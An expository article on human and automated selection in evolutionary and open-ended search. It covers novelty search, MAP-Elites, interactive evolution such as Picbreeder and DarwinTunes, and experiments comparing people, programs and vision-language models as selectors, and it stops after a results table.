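# Human and automated selection in evolutionary and open-ended AI search

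## How evolutionary search selects, and where people can take part

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that find good designs by making many candidates, keeping some and building on those. The candidates may be robot controllers, electronic circuits, programs or whole AI systems. Engineers use it when they can recognise a better answer but cannot work out the steps that lead there. Open-ended search is a newer, related approach that has no fixed final goal and aims to keep producing new and worthwhile results. Both rely on selection, the step that determines which candidates the search keeps and copies. A formula, a simulated world, a model trained on people's judgements or a person looking at a screen can make that choice, and researchers disagree about which of these should.

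### One turn of the loop

*The Basics*, a textbook chapter on evolutionary algorithms, uses the example of a robot that must learn to fetch a ball. Suppose a small neural network steers the robot, and a list of numbers (the strengths of the network's connections) determines how it drives. The search begins with a population of, say, six lists of random numbers. The program runs the robot once with each list and measures how far from the ball it stops. A *fitness function*, the rule that gives each candidate a score, is then applied to that distance. The score could be ten minus the distance in metres, so a robot that stops 4 metres short scores 6.

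The program then selects the two lists with the highest scores as parents and discards the other four. It makes six children by copying a parent with small random changes (mutation) or by joining parts of both parents (crossover), and the children replace the old population. Most children drive no better than their parents, but one may stop half a metre closer, and the next round of selection keeps it. These small gains add up over many generations.

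Keeping only the top scorers is the harshest selection rule. *The Basics* also describes tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them, and roulette-wheel selection, which gives every candidate some chance of breeding but favours the fitter ones. A harsh rule makes the population settle quickly on one kind of solution and lose variety. Whether that loss matters depends on how well the score measures progress towards the goal.

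### When the score points the wrong way

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) built a maze in which the fitness function misleads the search. A simulated robot has a fixed time to drive to a goal. Its sensors detect nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, but not the layout of the maze. The fitness function is the obvious one, a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out.

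One passage heads almost straight for the goal but ends at a wall just short of it, while the passage that reaches the goal leads away from it first. A robot that drives into the dead end scores well, so selection copies it. Its descendants end up in the same corner, where small changes to their steering only lower the score. But a robot that has learned to take the first bend of the true route finishes far from the goal, scores badly and leaves no descendants. An objective is *deceptive* when selecting for higher scores steers the search away from the goal.

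The discarded robot was a *stepping stone*, a candidate that leads to a later success though it may not resemble that success or score well itself. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* gives the example of feathers, which probably evolved for insulation and only later served for flight. Selecting early feathered animals for their ability to fly would have eliminated them.

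Deception can make selection by closeness to the goal no more effective than random scoring. In the harder of two mazes, Lehman and Stanley ran the search 40 times with each method. Selection by closeness produced a robot that reached the goal in 3 runs, and random scoring did so in 4. In the easier maze, every run that selected by closeness succeeded, compared with 21 of 40 with random scores.

### Selecting for novelty

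Their alternative was *novelty search*, which rewards behaviour unlike anything found before and ignores progress. It needs a description of each candidate's behaviour and a distance between descriptions. In the maze the behaviour is simply the spot where the robot ends up. The novelty score of a robot x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in this space of behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

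Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. In an example with three robots and k = 2, the goal is at (4, −3), behind a wall. Robots A and B have driven into the dead end, and C has gone down the other passage.

| Robot | Stops at | Distance from goal | Distances from the other two | Novelty ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 5 | 4 and 15 | (4 + 15) / 2 = 9.5 |
| B | (4, 0) | 3 | 4 and 13 | (4 + 13) / 2 = 8.5 |
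| C | (9, 12) | 15.8 | 13 and 15 | (13 + 15) / 2 = 14 |

Selection by closeness ranks the robots B, A, C. Selection by novelty reverses that order and puts C, the robot on the route to the exit, first.

In a real run, the neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive*, a stored collection of earlier candidates. Any robot whose novelty passes a threshold is added to the archive permanently, so later robots score little for returning to a place the search has already visited. Once the archive contains many robots that stopped in the dead end, a new robot can score well only by stopping somewhere else. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. In the easier maze, it needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for selection by closeness.

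Novelty search still relies on human guidance, because someone had to choose the robot's final position as the behaviour to compare. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its distance from the goal instead, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This measure treats two robots on opposite sides of the goal as the same if they are equally far from it, so the search can overlook a stepping stone that is the same distance from the goal as a dead end.

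### Keeping the best of each kind

Pure novelty search keeps poor candidates as readily as good ones if they are new. *Quality-diversity search* looks for a collection of candidates that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it using robot bodies as an example.

The user first picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. The program divides each feature into bands, which gives a grid with a cell for tall light robots, another for tall heavy ones, and so on. It generates some random designs, tests them and puts each in its matching cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the design there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. If the cell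 for the copy's height and weight is empty, the program puts the copy there. If the cell already holds a design, the program keeps the faster of the two.

Suppose the fastest robot so far is short and heavy and moves at 2 metres a second, and a mutation produces a tall, light robot that moves at 0.3. Ordinary selection for speed would discard the new robot. MAP-Elites keeps it because no other tall, light robot exists yet, and replaces it only when the search finds a faster robot of the same build. The algorithm stores the fastest robot of each build in a grid and breeds new robots from the ones stored there.

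Keeping a variety of designs can also help a search find the single best one. In a preliminary test, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina, with 20 runs for each method. MAP-Elites found better networks than a conventional evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of successful networks, they found that the lineages had passed through distant parts of the grid, so cells that nobody would have bothered to fill had provided stepping stones to designs in other cells. *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization* (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs that, on two hard combinatorial problems, MAP-Elites gets close to the best answer in a time that grows manageably with the size of the problem, while a standard evolutionary algorithm may need exponential time.

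Qin and colleagues also call the choice of features and fitness function a central open question of the field. For a walking robot, speed is an easily defined measure of fitness, but the choice between sorting gaits by symmetry, posture or joint use is largely arbitrary, and it shapes what the search finds. The structure of a picture or a game level offers natural features to sort by, but nobody has a formula for "beautiful" or "fun".

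### What "open-ended" means

MAP-Elites stops being interesting when its grid is full. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) observe in *Open-endedness* that most evolutionary algorithms run for a few days and then converge or get stuck. They contrast this with life on Earth, which they treat as a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. They want a process that endlessly produces new buildings, vehicles, algorithms and art. The maze illustrates a second, more practical motive. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) describes open-ended discovery as key to problems that nobody can solve by following a specified objective. Scientific research may have many such problems, and Stanley began building a team to work on them in 2025, according to Lila's *What's a science startup doing with an open-endedness team*.

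The word long had no agreed definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose one that depends on an observer: a system is open-ended if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the items up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are then:

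- Novelty: for any t and any later T, some still later T′ has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. With knowledge frozen at time t, a harder-to-predict item is always still to come.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the past always makes a given future item easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, since an observer who has learned the statistics of the static is no longer surprised by it. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it fails on learnability, because the observer can't use the old channels to predict the next one. Open-endedness also comes in degrees. Hughes and colleagues cite an agent that trained on a vast range of simulated tasks and kept showing new abilities for about a month before it levelled off.

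In this definition, the observer determines what is "interesting" by deciding which kinds of prediction error count. Hughes and colleagues prioritize human observers because they think the results should be valuable to people. But their observer only watches. A system could be open-ended to a human observer even if a program made every choice inside it, so the definition doesn't specify who should select.

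### Where people can act

People can take part most directly by choosing the parents. In *interactive evolution*, the program shows several candidates and a person picks which ones will breed, as visitors to the image-breeding website Picbreeder did.

People can instead rate a sample of candidates. A *preference model* learns from these ratings to predict people's judgements, then scores the candidates that nobody has time to look at. People also influence selection less directly when a search uses a large pretrained model trained on their writing and pictures, though they never see the candidates and may not know the search exists. Hughes and colleagues argue that such models have learned human notions of what is interesting and can therefore choose what to explore next.

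People also write the test or build the environment. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) calls this a hidden and often neglected human role, since the designer who chooses the fitness function and default settings shapes every later selection without taking part directly. Finally, people can approve which candidates the search copies further or which leave the laboratory. When the candidates are AI systems, that power distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people control which systems multiply, from an ecosystem scenario, in which the systems that spread best persist.

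*Multi-agent evolutionary systems for the generation of complex virtual worlds* (2016) divides evolutionary search into selection and recombination, and points out that people, programs or both can do either step. Human-coupled and automated selection are therefore better understood as ranges on a scale than as two separate categories. Human-coupled selection depends on people's judgement in every round or at set points, while in automated selection no person judges candidates during the run.

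At one end, the user does nearly everything. *Guiding Designs of Self-Organizing Swarms* (2013) describes a program in which the user decides when to mutate, mix or delete each simulated swarm, and contrasts it with the more usual kind of interactive evolution, where people only judge. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, left more of the work to the program. Users made a few important choices, and the program searched between them. They picked promising robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes and could then ask for one ordinary generation of offspring, a burst of novelty search or a burst of selection by fitness.

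In a more automated arrangement, the search runs without waiting for people. The system in *MLE Agents* (2026) continuously designs and tests recommendation models while engineers guide it. After eight failed attempts in a row to tune one component, the engineers listed failed directions for the system to avoid and directed it to a different part of the design. No one approved individual candidates, but the engineers changed how candidates were judged by correcting the objective when they found that it rewarded trivially predictable results.

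A single early human review can achieve less. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a human reviewer had to approve an AI agent's training strategy for improving another model, and the agent then worked alone. The reviewer changed the strategy, but the agent followed the new one as rigidly as it had followed its own, and the improvement did not last. People can also contribute only to the starting population. In *EvoRobogami* (2022), they added robot designs to it and then let the search run without them. The designs helped when the people who made them understood the problem reasonably well.

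Practitioners differ in how much control they want, and their needs change as they work. Experts interviewed for *EvoMaestro* (2026) about steering program evolution asked for anything from passive monitoring to step-by-step control, with the freedom to switch as the situation demanded.

Novelty search in the maze is close to the automated end, since no person judged any robot. But Lehman and Stanley still influenced the search by drawing the walls. When they removed two of the outer walls, robots could score as novel by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs. Selection by closeness to the goal solved it in 2.

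## Interactive evolution, in which people choose the parents

In interactive evolution, a person replaces the fitness function and the rest of the loop stays the same. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the best-known early version in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Users breed *biomorphs*, tree-like line drawings that can evolve to look like insects.

### A session from start to finish

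Nine numbers determine the shape of a biomorph. The program draws the parent biomorph in the middle of the screen and its offspring around it. *The Invention of Algorithmic Biology* (Bullock, 2006) describes a screen of nine drawings, while the website of the Watchmaker Suite, Dawkins's software, lists fourteen offspring. Each child has its parent's numbers with a small amount added or subtracted, so it looks slightly different, perhaps with wider forks or an extra level of branching.

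The user clicks on the drawing they like best. It glides to the middle, the program draws new offspring around it, and the user chooses again. The user never has to give a score or a reason. The session ends when the user has a drawing worth keeping or wants to stop.

Later programs kept this routine but changed how the computer makes each new generation. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network trained on photographs to turn any list of 20 numbers into a realistic picture of a shoe, a chair or a face. The program starts with 20 random lists and shows the user the resulting pictures. The user selects as many as they like and sets the size of the mutations with a slider. The program takes each of the child's 20 numbers at random from one of two selected parents and may then add noise. It also adds two entirely new pictures to each generation,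 so that the user keeps seeing features that the selected pictures lack.

Users who choose several parents can combine their features. Someone trying to recreate a particular face can pick one picture for its hair and another for the shape of its head, and hope that a child has both. Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to reproduce a shoe and then a face, with at least ten generations for each. Many matched the shoe within a few generations, but with faces they usually got only a few characteristics right. The best picture sometimes vanished in a later generation, so continuing too long could leave a user with a worse result.

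In *EvoCraft*, Grbic, Palm and colleagues (2020) applied interactive evolution to structures in the video game Minecraft. In each generation, a person picked one favourite, and the program gave it a fitness of 1 and all the others 0. In one run, the person set out to make a waterfall and kept choosing structures that contained water. After 30 generations, something like a waterfall appeared. The program also made some of the choices automatically, giving structures with too few blocks a fitness of 0 without displaying them.

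### Criteria that nobody can write down

In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2001) surveys about 250 papers on the method and explains why a search might rely on a person's judgement. Engineers can usually define the error they want to reduce, but for many products the only measure of success is how someone perceives the result. The user has a target in mind and judges how close each candidate comes to it. The program receives only these judgements, not the target itself, and uses them to search among the settings that produce the candidates.

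Hearing aids show the logic of interactive evolution better than art, its most obvious use. In the Japanese version of the survey, Takagi (2002) notes that only the wearer can tell how well a hearing aid works, because nobody else can hear what the wearer hears. Technicians conventionally test a patient's hearing with pure tones or bands of noise and set the device from the results. With interactive evolution, the wearer listens to speech, music or a noisy street through various settings and rates them, and the program breeds new settings from the ones rated highest. Wearers rated the outcome above that of a conventional method.

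Interactive evolution helps people less when they already know how to get what they want. Takagi describes a test in which people lit a computer-generated figure to create a particular mood, either by adjusting three lights by hand or by choosing among evolved arrangements. Evolution helped people with little or no lighting experience, who would otherwise have worked by trial and error, but it gave experienced designers no significant advantage.

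Users' preferences also shift easily during a session, as Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008) found in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*. The hearing-aid wearer wants the same thing throughout, so such shifts are errors, though perhaps not serious ones. Takagi cites simulations in which inconsistency measured in people had little effect on the search. One reason is that many settings are equally good, because the wearer can't hear the difference between them.

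A change of mind may be the most useful thing that happens to someone who is exploring. A user who is breeding pictures of insects may notice one that looks like a mask and decide to breed masks instead, whereas a fixed fitness function would keep rewarding insects.

### How much one person can judge

User fatigue limits interactive evolution more than anything else. According to Takagi, users will usually tolerate at most 10 or 20 generations. The population must also be small, because pictures have to fit on one screen. Sounds are even harder to compare, since a listener has to play them one at a time and remember the earlier ones. Grbic and colleagues add that tired users judge less consistently and with more bias, so the later choices in a long session are probably the worst.

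A user who looks at 15 images in each of 20 generations makes 15 × 20 = 300 judgements. Matching an automated run of 250,000 evaluations would take about 250,000 / 300 ≈ 833 such sessions, and matching the 18,000 evaluations that novelty search needed on average in Lehman and Stanley's easier maze would take 60. This count overstates how much judging people do, because someone who picks two images out of 15 has hardly weighed up the other 13. But a person's choice may move the search further than an automated score does, so the figures compare only the amount of judging, not the progress made.

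When users see only nine or fifteen candidates at a time and give up after a short session, a rare and valuable mutation may never appear. Some researchers have tried to solve this by having the program score most of the candidates. Suga and colleagues, for instance, let users rate a few representative candidates and estimated the scores of the rest. Others have brought in more people to do the rating.

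### Picbreeder

The Picbreeder website opened in August 2007 and divided the work among its visitors by letting each continue where another had stopped. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the site works.

A small network generates each image. The designers call it a *compositional pattern-producing network*, or CPPN. It receives the position of a pixel as coordinates x and y, together with the pixel's distance d from the centre, and outputs the colour and brightness at that point. The program runs the network once for every pixel to draw the whole picture. Inside the network, each node applies a simple function to the weighted sum of its inputs, and different functions give different patterns:

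- A brightness of sin(10x) gives vertical stripes, because the sine rises and falls again and again as x increases.
- A brightness of sin(10d) gives rings around the centre.
- A brightness of e^(−x²), a bell curve, gives a bright band with matching left and right sides, because x and −x have the same square.

When one node feeds into another, their patterns combine, for example into stripes that bend around a symmetrical shape. A picture of 500 by 400 pixels can take about 10^1,444,944 forms, nearly all of which resemble static. CPPNs make recognisable images easier to find because they favour the symmetry and repetition found in faces, animals and buildings.

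An algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) evolves the networks, starting with very small ones. Mutations change connection strengths and occasionally add a new connection or node, so a lineage can gain detail without losing the structure it already has. The average published image came from a network of about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

Visitors see 15 images and select between 1 and 14 of them as parents of the next generation. They can go back a generation, or ask for a new set if they like none of the images. When they are satisfied, they publish one image with a few descriptive tags. Any other visitor can then *branch* it by starting a new session from its network, which leaves the original unchanged on the site. One user took 40 generations to get from a random start to a landscape with a shoreline and a skyline. A branch from that picture produced a different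 landscape in 14 generations because the layout was already there.

Visitors also rate each other's images. Low-rated images stay on the site but are harder to find, since the front page features the top-rated and most-branched ones. The page also shows eight random images to give neglected ones a chance. Most top-rated images had parents that were not themselves top-rated, so if the site had kept only its favourites, it would have lost most of the parents of later favourites.

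The site's best-known example is a car. According to UT Austin's course slides, *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview*, one user had evolved a face like E.T.'s, and another used it as a starting point to breed more faces. In some of the offspring, the eyes moved down the picture until it began to look like a car, and the user switched to breeding cars. Nobody looking for a car would have started from an alien's face. The slides describe such histories as typical of the site's most interesting images and as a foundation for novelty search.

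Branching produced lineages far longer than one person would have had the patience to evolve. The median published image went through 11 generations in its final session but 135 in its total history. Of the 763 images in the top-rated category, only 1.97 per cent had a total history of 20 generations or fewer. Secretan and colleagues take this as evidence that a single user could hardly have produced the rest. It is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because users had branched 88 per cent of all the site's images from earlier ones, so short histories were uncommon among good and bad images alike. Longer histories were also barely associated with better ratings, with a correlation of only 0.088 between an image's total generations and its average rating.

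A better reason for crediting the users comes from an experiment in which Secretan and colleagues evolved CPPNs for similar numbers of generations but selected the parents at random. The resulting pictures had more structure than static, but none was recognisable. The site used the same kind of networks and mutations, so its faces, fish and spacecraft must owe a great deal to people's choices.

Picbreeder did not solve the problem of human effort, though. In its first three years it had over 85,000 visits but only about 500 registered users. Ten of them published more than half of the top-rated images, and one enthusiast published over 2,500 of the site's 7,500 images. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* gives a total of almost 10,000 images after seven years, so the site grew more slowly later. Its users had worked through more than 140,000 generations by the time Secretan and colleagues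 wrote. At 15 images per generation, that is about 2.1 million images, equivalent to about eight automated runs of 250,000 evaluations each.

### Votes, games and paid workers

Picbreeder's users did not have to agree, because anyone who disliked the direction of a lineage could start another branch. Visitors to the Living Image Project, a similar website, voted on one shared population, and the site made a new generation after every 300 votes. Secretan and colleagues report that it collected 8,346 votes in 14 months and completed only 25 generations. The voters also could not coordinate, so some could be pushing towards a face while others pushed towards an abstract pattern.

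Games can collect players' judgements without asking for them. In *Galactic Arms Race*, players fly spaceships and pick up weapons, and the game infers from their play which weapons to breed. UT Austin's slides report over 1,000 players and 379,081 evolved weapons in two months. The weapon total is far higher than Picbreeder's image total, but it includes every weapon evolved, while Picbreeder's counts only images that users thought worth publishing.

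Few tasks are fun enough for people to do unpaid, so Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, paid people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for money. A worker earned 5 cents for rating the appeal of nine images on a scale of one to five. Five workers rated each generation, and each run lasted ten generations. Altogether, 726 workers completed 2,300 tasks and were paid $115.

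The program had to turn five workers' ratings into one decision. In early tests, Lehman and Miikkulainen found that many of the interesting images divided opinion and that averaging the ratings favoured mediocre ones. For example, an image that gets 5 from two workers and 1 from the other three averages 2.6, so it loses to an image that gets 3 from everyone, even though the second image may be nobody's favourite. Lehman and Miikkulainen therefore gave each image offspring in proportion to the number of workers who had rated it highest.

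They also tried to avoid paying people to look at dull early pictures. In half of the runs of their first experiment, workers started from images that a program had already evolved to have unusual combinations of features such as symmetry and brightness. Other workers rated the final images from these runs significantly higher than the starting images, and higher than the final images of runs that began at random.

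A further experiment used a deliberately tedious task, arranging the same four pictures on a page, and the layouts still improved significantly over ten generations. Payment can therefore replace enjoyment as a motive, at least for short runs. A generation of nine images cost 25 cents, so 250,000 images at the same rate would cost about $6,900. That is affordable for a valuable design, but Lehman and Miikkulainen point out that the cost of paying people doesn't fall as computers get faster. Of the 620 workers in the image experiments, 419 did only one task and never saw the results of their choices. Workers who leave this quickly can supply preferences, but they have little chance to notice an unexpected image, such as a car, and start selecting for it instead.

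### DarwinTunes and the plateau

DarwinTunes, the longest of these experiments, bred short audio loops for 2,513 generations using ratings from 6,931 listeners (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012, *Evolution of music by public choice*). The program started with two random loops and bred their descendants for 100 generations without selection. Volunteers on the internet then rated loops on a five-point scale, and the program mated the highest-rated ones, mixing the parents' genes and adding mutations.

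The noise soon turned into something like music. Its average appeal rose quickly for some 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that software was used to measure the clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythms. Both qualities were associated with higher ratings, and they rose and then levelled off at about the same time as the ratings did.

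An obvious explanation is that the listeners had got what they wanted, or could no longer agree on what was better. The evidence points elsewhere. The researchers estimated which combination of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity listeners would like most, and the loops had not reached it. To find out what was holding them back, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation, a general description of evolutionary change. It splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

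Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is a loop's appeal, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is the average appeal of those offspring minus the loop's own. A bar marks an average over the population, and E is the average of the expression in brackets. The first part measures selection, the extent to which more appealing loops leave more offspring. The second measures transmission, or how much of a parent's appeal its offspring keep.

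For example, four loops with appeal 2, 3, 3 and 4 might leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 offspring. The average appeal is 3 and the average number of offspring is 1. The selection part is (0×2 + 1×3 + 1×3 + 2×4) / 4 − 3 = 0.5, so the listeners' choices alone would raise the average appeal by half a point. If the offspring are on average half a point less appealing than their parents, the transmission part is −0.5, which cancels that gain. Average appeal then stays the same even though listeners choose well in every generation.

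MacCallum and colleagues concluded that the plateau arose mainly because offspring had become too different from their parents to inherit what made the parents appealing. A likely reason is that a good loop depends on notes that fit together, so random changes can easily spoil it, while they do little harm to noise.

The plateau is therefore poor evidence that human judgement stops being useful after 600 generations. An automated evaluator with a perfect formula for musical appeal would have faced the same losses if it had used the same breeding method and selected no more strictly. The biomorph simulations in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* show a related limit on selection of any kind. Mutations produced simple biomorphs much more often than complex ones, and a moderately fit form that appeared often could take over the population before a fitter but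 rarer one appeared.

Human selection still mattered to the plateau. Stricter selection can make up for poor inheritance. A breeder who produces a hundred offspring and keeps the best one can make progress even if most are worse than their parents. This requires many judgements, and people make them slowly. MacCallum told Science Illustrated that the music had taken ten and a half days of human time. If those are 24-hour days, each generation received about six minutes of listening. An automated evaluator could have judged far more offspring in that time, but only if someone had known how to specify what the listeners liked.

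## Experiments that compare human and automated selection

A clean test of human selection would keep the candidates and mutations the same and change only whether a person or an algorithm chooses. Researchers have come closest to this with two simple, well-recorded systems, Picbreeder's image-drawing networks and Lehman and Stanley's deceptive mazes. Even in those experiments, something else usually changed too.

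### Breeding the same pictures again

Picbreeder's users took 74 generations to breed the Skull, one of the site's best-known images, and none of them had set out to make a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) made the Skull an explicit target and ran the same algorithm without human selection to see whether it would find the image again.

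They did this for six greyscale images from the site. They kept Picbreeder's networks and mutations but replaced the user with a fitness function, which compares a candidate with the target by the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If one of these values is c in the candidate and t in the target, the mismatch is

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a mismatch of 0.39 and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.92, so even a small gap produces a large mismatch. The candidate's fitness is 1 − err², where err is the average mismatch. Woolley and Stanley counted a fitness above 0.75 as a success. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

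| Target | Successful runs | Generations, program | Generations, users | Connections, program | Connections, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The program's figures are averages over its successful runs. Each failed run for the Skull tried 4.5 million candidates, whereas the users' path to it took 1,110 images (74 × 15).

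Woolley and Stanley blame the program's failures on deception. The Skull's ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program that selects for resemblance to a skull discards them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make matters worse, because it would penalise the doughnut even more heavily. The measure they used could guide a search when the task was easy enough. When the program was given the right wiring for the Simple image and had only five connection strengths to adjust, it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

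That is a good argument against comparing pixels. A more abstract measure, such as one that rewarded symmetry, might have kept some of the ancestors, but Woolley and Stanley did not test one.

The users' route also looks short partly because Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull after it had appeared. The program then had to reproduce an image that users had reached without aiming for it. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the Skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a human. They reply that Picbreeder's real achievement was its steady supply of recognisable images, including cars, dolphins and butterflies, rather than any single image. This is a good defence of searching without a fixed target, but it doesn't show that a person has to do the selecting, because the experiment never tried a program without a target.

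Later work suggests that searching for a target image caused much of the difficulty. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret as evidence that adding quality-diversity search helps a program re-evolve Picbreeder images. Quality-diversity search keeps good candidates of many kinds, so it can keep a doughnut that a search for skulls would discard.

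Even when the program succeeded, its networks were much larger than the originals. Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that a search for resemblance adds a small piece of network for each small improvement and never finds the simple rule behind the whole picture. But the best networks, which they published for half of the runs, are about the same size for both images, with 20 to 27 connections for the Simple image and 22 to 29 for the Skull. This is too large for the Simple image and only half the size of the original Skull network. The algorithm's settings or the length of the runs may therefore explain the size of the networks as well as the objective does.

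### People and novelty search in the same maze

Woolley and Stanley's 2014 maze experiment gave people and programs the same task. They recruited six users who knew evolutionary algorithms and novelty search, and each user evolved five successful robots for each of two mazes. The screen showed 12 robots at a time, each as a trail through the maze. Users could breed one new generation manually, run an optimiser that selected for closeness to the goal, or start a novelty search that ran in the background until it found at least 12 robots unlike any seen earlier in the session.

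A user can see the whole maze, but the fitness function measures only the distance to the goal. To find out how much that advantage mattered, Woolley and Stanley added a program that rewarded robots for following the correct route. They placed invisible waypoints along it and set the fitness to

f = n + (1 − d)

where n is the number of waypoints reached and d is the remaining distance to the next one, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A robot that has passed three waypoints and covered a quarter of the way to the fourth scores 3 + (1 − 0.75) = 3.25.

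In another control, five people each made six runs on each maze with the manual step and the optimiser but without novelty search. Every condition had 30 runs per maze. The table gives the average number of robots evaluated before one reached the goal, and the average number of hidden nodes (those between a network's inputs and outputs) in the successful networks.

| Who or what selected | Evaluations, medium maze | Evaluations, hard maze | Hidden nodes, medium | Hidden nodes, hard |
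|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| People without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Fitness with waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Fitness by distance to the goal | 55,066 | 4 of 30 runs succeeded | 2.9 | – |

People working with novelty search needed 3.3 times fewer evaluations than novelty search alone in the medium maze and 4.5 times fewer in the hard one. They also took less time, about five minutes in the medium maze and seven in the hard one. On average they made only 30 to 32 choices per run. They tended to ask for novelty early and use the optimiser at the end.

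Knowing the route explains little of this advantage, since the program with waypoints also used the route and did about as well as novelty search. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people notice other signs of promise. For example, a robot that doubles back and then returns to the right path may get further than its rivals but still be a poor choice of parent.

Human judgement alone wasn't enough either. In the hard maze, people without novelty search needed almost as many evaluations as the program with waypoints. They also had to make 1,180 choices on average, and these runs took so long that most users could not finish one in one sitting. The successful method used novelty search to produce a varied set of robots and had people choose among them.

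Network size is better evidence that human selection has an effect of its own. In the hard maze, people without novelty search and the program with waypoints used similar numbers of evaluations, but the people's networks averaged 1.2 hidden nodes and the program's averaged 3.5. The similar numbers of evaluations matter because longer searches have more chances to add nodes, so the fastest method would probably have produced the smallest networks whether or not people did the selecting.

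The combined method may have benefited from smaller mutations. Its manual step and optimiser changed connection strengths with a mutation strength of 0.1, while the fully automated searches used 0.8 throughout. People working without novelty search also had the larger mutations in their manual step. A stronger automated comparison would have explored with novelty search first and then switched to small mutations. Woolley and Stanley point out that published hybrids of novelty and fitness had performed several times worse than the users in their study, but they did not test a hybrid under the same conditions. The 30 runs in the combined condition also came from only six people, all specialists, who could learn from one run to the next.

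Woolley and Stanley (2013) argue in an earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, that researchers who want full automation overlook the work they put into writing fitness functions. They think a few minutes of selecting by hand may be a better use of a researcher's time, though they did not measure how long it takes to write a good fitness function.

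### AI models in place of Picbreeder's users

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by default. At the start of each session, the model received 100 images from the shared archive, including top-rated, frequently branched, recent and random ones. It could branch one of them or start afresh, and then bred and published an image as Picbreeder's users had. Other copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5.

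Every session lasted 20 generations, close to the human average of 22. Earle and colleagues fixed the length because models that could publish at any time did so almost immediately and then stopped. Each run had 2,000 sessions, each producing one image, and they repeated each setting six times with different random seeds. Their human data came from the historical record of 9,758 published images.

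They measured how evenly each archive's family tree branched, and they scored the images themselves in three ways. All three scores rely on pretrained models that convert images or phrases into lists of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists:

- *Semantic recall* measures how well the archive depicts common things. For each of 1,824 nouns, the program finds the image that matches it best, and the score reflects the strength of these matches. An archive full of excellent fish scores badly because most nouns have no good match.
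- *Visual coverage* measures how widely the images differ. The program picks 100 images that are far apart and draws a sphere of the same size around each. The score is the smallest radius at which the spheres contain every image.
- *Semantic coverage* applies the same method to one-sentence captions of the images, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes.

For example, the program might pick two representatives from four images on a line. If the images lie at 0, 1, 10 and 11, it picks 0 and 11, and a radius of 1 covers all four. If they lie at 0, 5, 10 and 15, it picks 0 and 15, and the radius has to be 5.

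| Who or what selected | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (historical archive) | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
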